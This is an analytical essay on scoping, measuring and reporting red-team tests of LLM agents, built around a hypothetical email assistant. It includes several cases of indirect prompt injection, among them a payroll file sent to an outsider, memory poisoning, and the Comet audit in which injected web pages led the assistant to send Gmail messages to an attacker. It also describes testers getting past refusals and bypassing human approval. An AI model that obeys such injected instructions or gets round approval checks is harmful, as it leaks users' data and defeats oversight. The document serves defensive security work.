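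When attackers adapt, they change their attacks more than their goals. Outsiders may keep wanting contracts and payroll files for years, so D could be fairly stable even if their messages change every week. Testers go wrong when they hold the messages fixed too and treat the result as the success rate that real attackers will achieve.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short formal argument that a success rate averaged over a fixed mix of attacks cannot exceed the rate for an attacker who has all of the same attacks and picks the best one for each case. Suppose one malicious email works on everyone in sales and nobody in finance, while another does the reverse. A tester who picks between them at random will succeed half the time, and an attacker who knows each employee's department will succeed every time. The tester's figure is therefore a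 lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve, though an unskilled attacker may do worse.

Averages also hide the easiest targets. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes this problem in early research on whether attackers could tell whose records a model had been trained on. That research reported average success and so underestimated the risk. Later researchers looked for the unusual records that attackers could identify as training data with high confidence.

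*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, set AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios to measure what happens when the attacker can change course. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time if only their first move counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time if they had 15 rounds and could learn from each response. These results are weaker evidence for the objection than they appear to be, because they compare one attempt with 15. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time, even without learning. A fairer comparison would let a second attacker repeat its opening move 15 times.

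The results by scenario also show that average rates can hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. If the email assistant resembled that scenario, the overall rates would be of little help to a company choosing a model for it.

Defenders of measurement can answer the objection by defining the failure rate for a particular attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, do this with seven safeguards around two older open models, using attackers who know which defence they face. On one of the models, an automated attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time when a second model screened prompts and responses. They then tried another kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, and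 it got past the screening model 19% of the time. They conclude that a safeguard's strength can be stated only for a particular attacker and a particular protected model.

They also explain why a company can't test its defences separately and multiply the results. Suppose the email assistant has a filter on incoming mail and a check on outgoing mail, and each lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks will pass both. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same inputs, the combined rate is

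p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

which comes to 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. Even this holds only if both defences see the same message. An attacker who tailors a message to the whole product faces a different problem, so the tester has to attack the whole product to learn the rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their own work confused these quantities. It described defences as failing on the same inputs when each had faced different ones.

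If the attacker adapts, the tester must also count trials differently. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge. A company could hire ten testers to spend a week each trying to steal a contract, and report that three succeeded. That would estimate a rate the company wants to know, but the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 65%. Making the attacker part of the estimand is a sound reply to the objection, but with human testers it loses most of the precision that made a failure rate attractive.

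Testers can recover some of that precision by splitting the question in two. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) separates the chance of a harmful response to one exact prompt from the attacker's search for worse prompts, and reports both for a given number of queries. Four models produced no harmful responses at temperature zero, but their results on the paper's measure still differed by a factor of about 100. A tester could estimate the first quantity for the email assistant with little effort by repeating a message many times, and reserve human testers' time for searching for worse prompts.

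Neither quantity covers an attack that nobody has thought of. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent test prompts produce no harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. The result sets no limit for other kinds of prompts unless the tester can show how the test resembles real use. That is hard to show without a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. For most products, then, the distribution and the attacker in the threat model are informed guesses, but writing them down at least lets readers of the report disagree with them.

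### Red teaming that does not measure

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to rates that someone might compare, because red teaming often aims only to find examples. A tester may spend a week exploring the email assistant and discover that it treats text in calendar invitations as instructions, a route the developers had never considered. The tester has no list of goals and no meaningful number of attempts to divide by, and a percentage would not help the engineer who has to close the route.

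The authors still think part of their framework applies here, especially the distinction between the success criteria and the judge's approximation of them. For example, if the assistant only drafted an email with the payroll file attached, and the employee deleted the draft, the tester and the company have to agree on whether that was a failure.

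## The view that one serious failure is enough

Suppose the assistant does send the payroll file to a stranger on another run. The tester has seen this happen once and can't say how often it would happen again. On the third view of a finding, the company already knows enough to act, because one success proves the harm is possible.

### Why a single success can be enough

In February 2026, Microsoft advised developers to set clear "never do" boundaries for their AI systems. A company might decide that its email assistant must never send payroll files to anyone outside. Even a thousand clean runs can't prove that the assistant respects this boundary. One leak is enough to show that it doesn't, so the tester doesn't need to count attempts for that purpose.

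One leak may do most of the damage, because a company can't make a payroll file private again once a stranger has read it. Microsoft says that in very large deployments, a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. That would take billions of interactions a day, which few products have. At a company where 200 employees each make 20 requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every 250 days. The argument from scale is therefore much weaker for a small company, unless someone is attacking it, because an attacker can keep sending messages until one works.

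A better argument is that a single leak exposes an ordinary software defect. For a leak to happen, the model has to output a call to the sending tool, which it may do on only 2% of runs. The software around the model then carries out that call every time, because nothing in it forbids sending payroll files to outside addresses. Engineers can reproduce this defect by making the same call themselves. *Modern AI Red Teaming* (2026) by Mindgard, a company that sells such testing, similarly distinguishes between probabilities, which determine how often risky behaviour occurs, and vulnerabilities in the surrounding system, which determine how much damage it can do.

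### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

To calculate an attack success rate, a tester needs a list of goals, which can only include harms someone has already thought of. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking for this reason. They work with Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined, and make it easy to compare models on the same data. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can uncover new kinds of harm and risks specific to one product. These discoveries can later become benchmark questions.

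In one operation, the team tested whether a persuasive model could run scams. The testers got past the model's refusals and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This proof of concept did not measure how often people would fall for the scam. It was useful because it showed that someone could build an automated scammer from readily available parts, a possibility that a benchmark of known harms might never have tested.

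Microsoft's list of the ways AI agents fail has changed in a similar way. Microsoft based the first version, published in April 2025, on early red teaming, internal consultation and interviews with outside practitioners. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of testing deployed agents. The testers confirmed some of the original predictions, disproved others and found failures nobody had anticipated. One new category is *session context contamination*, in which an attacker introduces material early in a long session that skews later steps without any single step triggering a safety control. Some of the other additions reflect new technology, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen, so not all seven can be attributed to red teaming.

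Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a tester finds a prompt that elicits harmful content, nobody may know how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the content is harmful. They would rarely disagree about a leaked payroll file, but the other questions would remain. Microsoft's red team has testing software, PyRIT, that can repeat attacks at scale, partly to estimate how likely a failure is. The team therefore can use failure rates too, once it knows what to measure.

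### Assume the model will follow the wrong instruction

A design-level test starts by assuming that the model will fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that developers who give a language model untrusted input must assume it will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information in the input. They cite a theoretical result that, for any output the model has a non-zero chance of generating, there is a sufficiently long prompt that will elicit it. An attacker might not be able to find such a prompt or fit it into an email, so the result is a reason for caution but is little help in judging any particular attack.

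If developers can't rule out failure, some risk will remain even with every defence in place. Microsoft's February post describes this *residual risk* as "an expected property of non-determinism" rather than an engineering failure. The designers' job is then to limit the damage a failure can cause.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a language model to a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

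The next step is to work out what the model could reach. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) describes how the consultancy NCC Group does this. Testers imagine replacing the model with an attacker who has the same data and tools, and then work out what that attacker could do. In a conference talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) adds a grid that compares the sources of a model's input with the places its output goes. Testers use it to look for routes from a source an attacker can write to, through the model, to a place where the attacker's text could do harm. An outsider can write to the email assistant's inbox, and the assistant's output can reach the sending tool, so the route exists before anyone has written a malicious message.

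This kind of test relies more on documents and interviews than an ordinary penetration test does. Brauchler wants clients to provide architecture documents, the model's standing instructions and an expert who can answer questions. Inconsistent models are slow to test from outside, and asking the architect about some weaknesses can take less effort than exploiting them. A report may therefore include a finding that nobody has demonstrated, which goes further than the claim that one failure is enough. Such a finding would not qualify for a bounty that requires a working demonstration. Live testing remains useful because a diagram may leave out a check that blocks the expected attack route, or leave out another route.

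Three terms from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) help describe the results. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything it could read or do and everywhere it could send information. Its *effective blast radius* is what remains of the blast radius when the security controls work. Its *maximum completed effect* is the worst result it could cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the email assistant needs approval to send anything, it may be able to read every file the employee can open but complete nothing worse than a draft. OpenAI warns that although approval limits sending, the assistant has already read the information, which could still leave by another permitted path.

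### Reducing what the model can reach

Microsoft (2025) divides defences against prompt injection into two kinds. A probabilistic defence, such as a filter that looks for malicious text, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, and designs its products so that some successful injections do not harm customers.

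Permissions are the most direct way to do this. Brauchler's rule is that a model should be trusted only as much as its least trusted input. The software can therefore change the model's tools as its input changes. The email assistant might have the sending tool when an employee types a request, and lose it as soon as a stranger's message enters the input. But then it can't reply to strangers, which is one of the things people want an email assistant to do.

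Separating untrusted content preserves more of the product's usefulness. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* describes a design with two instances of a model. Applied to the email assistant, it would work as follows:

1. One instance receives the employee's requests and can use the tools, but never sees incoming mail.
2. When the employee asks for a summary, ordinary code passes the mail to a second instance, which has no tools.
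3. The code displays the second instance's summary to the employee and gives the first instance only a placeholder.

An injected instruction could then distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send a file. The protection fails if the first instance later reads the summary, perhaps because the employee asks it to reply to a point in one of the messages. Brauchler allows code to pass simple values between the instances, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. The design also has a single point of failure, because an attacker who finds another way to get text to the first instance can again reach all its tools.

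Brauchler overstates the protection that such patterns and input checks provide when he says in his talk summary that they "completely mitigate" injection attacks. His claim draws on NCC Group's work with dozens of applications, but by his own account, a successful injection can still produce a false summary, which could persuade an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice. A model without tools may also leak data through the images or links the application displays.

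Human approval is useful when a company wants to keep a risky function. For instance, Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes checking risky actions with the user as "the last line of defense".

Microsoft's red team found human approval to be a weak defence. In its 2026 taxonomy, bypassing it is the failure that testers exploited most consistently. Sometimes they relied on users growing tired of approval requests, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each seemed harmless. Several engagements produced serious outcomes with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Microsoft describes the frequency of bypasses as "very high" but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell how often approval worked.

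The red team recommends that software split combined actions before asking for approval and describe each one using the underlying tool calls, not the agent's own description. Actions that are harder to reverse or could do wider damage should need stronger approval. The email assistant's approval prompt would then show the outside address and the name of the payroll file, instead of asking the employee to approve "the requested update".

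### How the finding would read for the email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by its system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. The payroll leak might appear in a report like this, with the attack text left out:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Test copy of the email assistant, with file search and the sending tool enabled |
| Actor | An outsider who can email staff but has no account |
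| Observation | When an employee asked for an inbox summary, the assistant sent a payroll file to an outside address. This happened once, and the tester did not estimate a rate. |
| Weakness | The model can read strangers' messages and send mail in the same session. The sending tool accepts any recipient and any attachment. |
| Impact | Any file the employee can open could leave the company without a further decision. |
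| Mitigation | Remove the sending tool when outside mail enters the input. Block payroll attachments to outside addresses in ordinary code. Require approval for other outgoing mail. |
| Residual risk | The assistant may produce false summaries, disclose data by another route, or send something that an employee approves by mistake. |

The engineer can test the attachment block without the model. A short program calls the sending tool with a payroll file and an outside address, and the call should fail every time. Security teams can then retest the block as simply as they would retest ordinary software, but the test doesn't show whether the model has become better at resisting malicious messages.

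A good repair also covers more than the reported case. Microsoft's 2025 account describes a flaw, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger, in which an image displayed by the application could send a user's data to an outside server. Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and took similar steps against other routes, including certain untrusted links. It could do this without knowing how often the original attack worked.

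Reports about AI memory led to broader changes. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) draws on cases from Rehberger and two other researchers, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, and sets out five design principles. In its hypothetical example, an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and takes no immediate action. Days later, an unrelated message triggers those instructions, and the assistant stores the attacker's content in its memory, after which the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. A tester who stopped after the first session would record no failure.

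One of the principles is that deterministic systems outside the model should control access to memory. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy likewise suggests requiring external authentication or validation for every memory update. The tester who found the email assistant's payroll leak should therefore also check whether an outsider's message can change the stored notes.

### If almost every system can fail

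The main objection to this view is that a patient tester can make nearly any system fail. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. If one success is enough for a finding, every model may receive the same verdict, as in CAISI's competition, and a company can't use the verdict to choose between them. The company also can't show progress, because its engineers might reduce an attack's success rate from 10% to 0.1% and testers could still report that the attack is possible.

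A red-team engagement that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the testers may have missed something. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that red teaming may be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". A company that advertises its red teaming without saying what changed as a result is open to this criticism.

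Defenders of existence proofs can accept that such proofs don't rank models, a task Bullwinkel and colleagues leave to benchmarks. Design-level findings can still be used to compare how much an attacker gains from success. Suppose two email assistants use the same model and follow an outsider's instruction 2% of the time. One can send any file to any address, and the other can only display a false summary. The second is clearly safer, even though their injection rates are equal. A company can likewise show progress by reducing the number of harmful outcomes the model can cause, and confirm each reduction with an ordinary retest.

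This comparison works best when one product can do everything harmful that the other can, and more. If one assistant can leak payroll files and another can delete a mailbox, someone has to judge which outcome is worse. Many companies will also keep some risky functions. Microsoft's guidance on indirect injection lists the drawbacks of layered defences, including added complexity, slower responses and legitimate actions blocked by mistake. OpenAI warns that staff may turn to less governed tools if controls make legitimate work difficult. If a company keeps the sending tool connected for these reasons, it again needs to know how often injections will succeed.

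The reply is weakest for jailbreaks in which the text itself is harmful. If an employee coaxes the assistant into writing a threatening letter, removing the sending tool doesn't solve the problem, because the employee can copy the letter from the screen. For jailbreaks, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of red teaming and repair until attacks take more effort than they are worth. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. But to find out whether attacks have become harder, testers have to measure how much effort an attacker needs, which they can't do from one successful jailbreak.

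## What an engagement covers and what it leaves out

An *engagement* is a piece of security testing with an agreed target, rules, time limit and report. The people who set these terms also determine, often without noticing, which failures the testers can find. The tester found the payroll leak because the company let them send mail from outside and left the assistant's sending tool switched on. Without that tool in the test copy, the same message could at worst have corrupted a summary, and the company might have concluded that its payroll files were safe.

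### How far early engagements diverged

Feffer and Sinha compared six early exercises: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and a public event at DEF CON. A few had a narrow purpose, such as finding risks to national security. More often the organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour of any kind, hoping that a loose brief would bring in varied attacks. But some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harms that took more skill to elicit may have gone untested.

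The exercises also differed in what people tested and how long they had. Crowdsourced teams had limited time and could reach the model only through its API. Invited experts had more time, and some received versions of the model without its safety guardrails. A failure in such a version is evidence about the model, but a customer may never be able to cause it. Some organisers ran only one round, while others used the first round to decide where to look next. Half of the organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

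Microsoft's own advice from that period focused more on training data. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told reviewers to assume that attackers had corrupted this data, and called such poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. They also asked which of a product's actions could harm customers, and current guidance still includes that question. But a reviewer who worked through their list would learn much more about the data used to train the email assistant's model than about the messages the assistant receives each morning.

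Feffer and Sinha drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the exact version of the model, the guardrails already in place, the level of risk the company will accept, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. Whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's deserves more attention than it usually gets. An expert with a week and the design documents may find a route that no outsider would, and a determined attacker may find within days a route that a volunteer missed in an hour.

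### Scoping a test of the email assistant

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft advises teams to identify their assets, the things they want to protect, before considering attacks. Its list goes beyond the contracts and payroll files that most people would start with for the email assistant. It also includes users' safety, their trust in what the system tells them, the integrity of instructions and context, and the integrity of the agent's actions and their consequences.

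The last two matter because an assistant can do harm without leaking anything. It might send the right file to the wrong colleague, or accept a meeting that the employee wanted to decline. Trust is harder to test, but a tester can at least check whether an outsider's message can make a summary false. Microsoft warns, without giving figures, that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. If the scope lists only files, testers have no reason to record a false summary as a finding.

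The "never do" boundaries follow from the asset list. Each boundary also gives testers an attack goal, because it defines a failure in advance. Boundaries can also rule out a feature before testing starts. If a company can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, Microsoft takes that as a sign to rethink the feature.

Next the team maps the system as it runs, which may differ from the design documents. Microsoft pays particular attention to *prompt assembly*, the step in which the software builds the model's input. For the email assistant, an engineer would list every source that can contribute text to the input and note who can write to that source, what filters the text passes through, and whether the software stores the text. The team also has to track text as it changes form. If the assistant summarises a stranger's message on Monday and stores the summary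 as a note, the same content comes back on Tuesday looking like the assistant's own memory.

A map like this also helps testers interpret a clean result. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange (the AI project of a non-profit software security foundation), gives a procedure for products that search documents. The tester first uploads a harmless marked document through the real process and confirms that the search finds it, and only then plants an attack the same way and examines what the model does with it. Without the first step, a clean result could mean that the model resisted the attack or that the attack never reached it. The tester should also query the search component directly with another user's credentials. If it returns passages that user isn't allowed to see, the product fails the test, even if the model would have declined to repeat them.

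The team next records what each tool can do, whose permissions it uses, and whether ordinary code enforces the approval step. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check that each control works under normal conditions before they attack it, because otherwise they can't tell a control that an attacker has defeated from one that never worked. It also treats a rule that exists only in the system prompt as unenforced, since a prompt injection may override it.

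When choosing which attackers to consider, Microsoft has the team ask who they are, what they want, and how the system could help them, by design or not. Microsoft also includes accidental misuse, in which nobody intends harm. Employees may credit the assistant with more expertise than it has, use its output for a purpose the developers never considered, or accept errors because the product makes them hard to notice. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives an example in which testers asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot about the legal blood alcohol limit for driving. When they asked in English, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries. A driver in Japan could break the law by following that advice, with no attacker involved. The testers would have missed this error if their scope had covered only Japanese.

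The remaining choices set the conditions of the test, much like those in Chouldechova and colleagues' probabilistic threat model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers use the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration of the live product. It also calls for rules on approved tools, data handling, emergencies and restoring the system afterwards. It suggests that testers may learn more about a product built into a company's processes if they have some inside knowledge or assume that an attacker has already got in. Microsoft would like teams to discover misuse through their logs and not mainly through user complaints, so the scope might also include checking whether anyone at the company noticed the attack.

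An agreed scope for the email assistant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | Contracts, payroll files and board minutes; accurate summaries; mail that goes out only as the employee intended |
| Never do | Send payroll files outside the company; delete mail without approval |
| Untrusted input | Messages, attachments, calendar invitations, shared files, notes from earlier sessions |
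| Tools and approvals | Search, open and send, with no approval step at present |
| Actors | An outsider with no account; an employee after other people's files; an employee who relies on a wrong summary |
| Configuration | Named model version, system prompt, temperature and permissions, all matching the live product |
| Access | Testers may read the design documents but attack only by routes open to the actors above |
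| Limits | Ten working days; 25 attempts per goal, with the memory reset between attempts except in tests of memory |
| Not tested | The mail server itself; languages other than English; instructions hidden in images |

Every entry in the last row is a place where the assistant could still fail. Most readers of the finished report will skip this row to get to the findings, although it shows how much a short list of findings is worth.

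### What the guides require

Microsoft's procedure produces a threat model, but a team that follows it still has to design the tests. Three other guides cover testing. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* takes testers through four phases: the model, the guardrails and data around it, the wider system, and the product in use by people and other agents. OWASP AI Exchange gives procedures for testing particular threats. The Cloud Security Alliance produced the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) with OWASP AI Exchange. That guide sorts its tests for agents into twelve categories, including manipulation of an agent's memory and actions that nobody can trace afterwards.

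| Guidance | Where scoping starts | Repeated runs | Untested areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assets and "never do" boundaries | Teams should consider the range of likely behaviour; no number of runs | A response plan for every threat identified; no rule for reporting gaps |
| OWASP | The most critical applications | Several attempts per prompt, with 15 as an example | Agree exclusions in advance and track coverage |
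| OWASP AI Exchange | Objectives, then a threat model | Run tests several times and report rates | Agree minimum coverage in advance; report gaps as findings |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Twelve categories of threat to agents | Identical inputs may lead to different actions; one suggested measure is the share of attempts that succeed | The guide lists its own exclusions |

The guides are more complementary than the table suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide (Huang et al., 2025) excludes threat modelling, risk ranking, conventional application testing, repairs, and tests of a model in isolation. For most of these, it refers readers to other documents, including OWASP's guide for model testing. OWASP AI Exchange in turn recommends the Alliance's guide for red-team exercises on agents. A company that used only the Alliance's guide would have many tests but no method for deciding which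 ones mattered to its product. For example, the tests in the physical systems category don't apply to an email assistant.

OWASP's advice on repeated runs has elements of all three views of a finding. It calls for statistically rigorous methods, which fits the view that a finding is a failure rate. It also accepts that a single successful injection may indicate a vulnerability, and then recommends further tests to see whether the success is reproducible. Its example threshold is that testers should flag a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds "after 15 attempts". If this means at least one success in 15, testers would miss the 2% attack on the email assistant about 74% of the time. OWASP presents the figure of 15 as an illustration and gives no argument for it.

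The Cloud Security Alliance's measure in the table, the share of attempts that succeed, comes from *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an online summary of Huang's guide. The summary also lists the time a company takes to contain a weakness and the number of malicious actions it fails to detect. Those two measures describe the defenders as much as the assistant, so a single score combining them with the first would be hard to interpret.

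OWASP AI Exchange has the strictest and most useful rule on untested areas. Before testing begins, the team decides which parts of the system it will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The report must list anything the team doesn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Testers should also test single messages and long conversations separately, since an attack that fails in the first exchange may succeed by the tenth. A company whose report lists no successful attacks would then know whether the testers had tried long conversations.

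The rule is limited because testers can report only the gaps they know about. If they haven't realised that the assistant reads calendar invitations, they won't list those as untested. Carefully mapping untrusted input reduces this problem but can't remove it.

OWASP AI Exchange also tells testers to set aside attacks whose success the company would accept, and to keep them in case the company's tolerance for risk changes. This saves effort, but it can change the results without anyone noticing, because any success rate then covers only the harms the company cares about. Two companies with the same assistant but different tolerances could publish quite different rates.

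OWASP has since released a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists eight phases for the manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it. The first three phases, which come before any attack, are planning, reconnaissance, and mapping every point where someone can reach or influence the system. The manual's measures include the attack success rate and pass@k, which is usually the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds. OWASP seems to be moving towards measurement, although the draft may still change.

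### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the engagement, which took place in April 2025. Comet's sidebar assistant can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. It can therefore open a user's mail if they are logged in to Gmail.

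The testers began with a threat model. They divided the product into two *trust zones*, areas within which components face similar risks and rely on each other. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then examined the assistant's tools for fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the history, and treated each as a path for data between the zones. They concluded that an attacker might use the tools to steal private data from sites where the user was logged in, or to act in the user's name.

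Trail of Bits then developed four prompt-injection techniques and built five working demonstrations from them. All five had the same outcome. A user asked the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The published findings consist of these demonstrations, each with the techniques it used and the steps the assistant took, followed by five recommendations for any company that builds AI products:

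1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust.
3. Build a library of injection tests and run it regularly.
4. Give the agent only the permissions its main job requires.
5. Validate and monitor the agent's input as one would any other untrusted input.

This is convincing proof that the harm was possible. Five routes to the same mailbox are hard to dismiss as bad luck, and Perplexity didn't need a failure rate to see that a web page should not be able to empty a user's inbox. Kyle Polley, the company's head of security, credits the work with helping it "identify and close these gaps before launch".

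The public account is less useful to anyone who wants to repeat or extend the test. It gives no model version, number of attempts or success rate, and describes frequency in words such as "often" and "more likely". Without numbers, readers can't judge how much evidence supports Trail of Bits' conclusion that one attack needed its accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the mistakes, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. The conclusion may be right, because small changes of wording can matter a great deal. But if an attack works half the time, a tester who runs it once before an edit and once after will see a success followed by a failure a quarter of the time, even if the edit made no difference. Trail of Bits may have run both versions many times, but readers can't tell from the account.

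The account also has no demonstration of the second harm in the threat model, which is acting in the user's name, for example by sending a message or buying something. All five demonstrations stole mail. Trail of Bits does not explain whether its testers tried such actions and failed, or spent their time on other work. OWASP AI Exchange's rule would require a report to make this clear. Perplexity's private copy may do so, since consultancies rarely publish everything they give a client.

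The omissions became more important after the launch. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described an indirect prompt injection in Comet that Chaikin had found for Brave, which makes a competing browser. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* counts reports from several research organisations between August and October. These reports are not enough to show that the April audit was poor, since a repair may have failed, the browser may have changed, or the later researchers may have found routes outside the audit's scope. Outsiders could begin to work out which if they had a version number and a list of what the testers had covered.

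### The model, the application or the people using it

Trail of Bits tested the assistant inside the browser. Giving the same text to the model alone would have shown only whether it tended to follow such instructions, because there would have been no Gmail session to steal from. Some testers still have reasons for starting with the model.

Model tests are quick, and a team can run them before the product exists. OWASP argues that developers can find and fix many problems at this stage with automated tools, then use the results to direct later tests of the application. A team can send the same set of prompts to any model, so the results also help a company compare suppliers or notice that a model has changed. When the harm is in the text itself, as with the employee's threatening letter, testing the model comes fairly close to testing the whole product.

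OWASP warns that a model can pass most automated tests and still be insecure, or fail them and still be secure, because the tests may have been designed for a different type of model. It also notes that common tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT, typically suit standalone models or web interfaces. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* looks for the gaps this leaves when the target is an agent. Teams may test the model because their tools make that easy, and learn little about the parts of the product that could do the most harm, a risk similar to what Feffer and Sinha observed about hurried testers.

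The evidence for testing the application is stronger. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, shown at the Black Hat conference in 2024, that reached sensitive data mostly by exploiting loose search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model. No test of the model would have revealed those permissions. In Comet, too, the danger came from combining a model that followed instructions on a web page with tools that could reach a logged-in mailbox. The study that found real applications more vulnerable than researchers' test versions also supports testing the application.

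However, an application test may not show why attacks failed. If a filter blocks every malicious message the testers send to the email assistant, they still don't know whether the model would have obeyed those messages. An attacker who finds wording that passes the filter may face no other defence. OWASP therefore suggests checking whether weaknesses found in the model also appear in the full system, which shows how well the surrounding defences protect against them.

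Some failures appear only when people are involved. OWASP's final phase covers staff who trust the system too much, confused hand-offs between people and software, and attackers who manipulate the people in between. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or a stream of approval requests can get a person to approve something they would normally refuse. The best reason to test this is that Microsoft's red team consistently bypassed human approval. If testers stop when the approval prompt appears, they will count that prompt as a successful defence.

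Evidence about people is limited. Testers who play employees know they are in a test. Experiments on real staff need permission and some deception, and the results may not last, because people become more careful after a warning and less careful when busy.

The choice of target can change the result considerably. Suppose the email assistant's model obeys an injected instruction in 20% of attempts. A filter stops half of those, and employees approve 30% of the harmful drafts that remain. Testers would report 20% for the model, 10% for the application up to the approval prompt, and 3% for the application with its users. If employees became so used to the prompt that they approved everything, the last figure would rise to 10% without any change to the software.

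To settle the dispute, testers would have to pursue the same goals at all three levels, with the same model version, number of attempts and standard of success. They would have to repeat this for many products. If the models that resisted best on their own also resisted best inside products, companies could choose between them with cheap tests of the models alone. The results from Jain, Hartmann and Li give some reason to doubt that the rankings would match, since the model with the slightly better overall rate did far worse in one scenario. Testing whether approval prompts work would require separate trials that mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones and recorded what employees did.

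Until someone does this, most companies will choose partly by price. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full product and its infrastructure. A company that rents its model and can afford only one kind of test should probably test the application. It can't retrain the model, but it can remove a tool, narrow a permission or rewrite an approval prompt, and an application test is more likely to show which of these changes it needs. A company that trains models for others, by contrast, can change how the model responds to an injected instruction, but it can't control whether a customer connects that model to a payroll folder.

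## How many attempts to make and report

The agreed scope for the email assistant gives testers 25 attempts at each attack goal. It could have given them one attempt, which would be much cheaper, or 200, which would expose weaknesses that 25 would probably miss. The reported attack success rate could be very different depending on that number, even though the assistant would be the same.

### The agent-hijacking study

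In January 2025, CAISI published the agent-hijacking study that made 25 attempts at each of five goals. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. But few published tests show as clearly how much a result depends on the testers' choices.

The researchers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each test, the agent uses simulated tools to carry out an ordinary task and encounters a prompt injection while doing so. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding attacker tasks for three risks it had not covered: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing user data in bulk, and automated phishing. They frequently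 got the agent to do each of the three.

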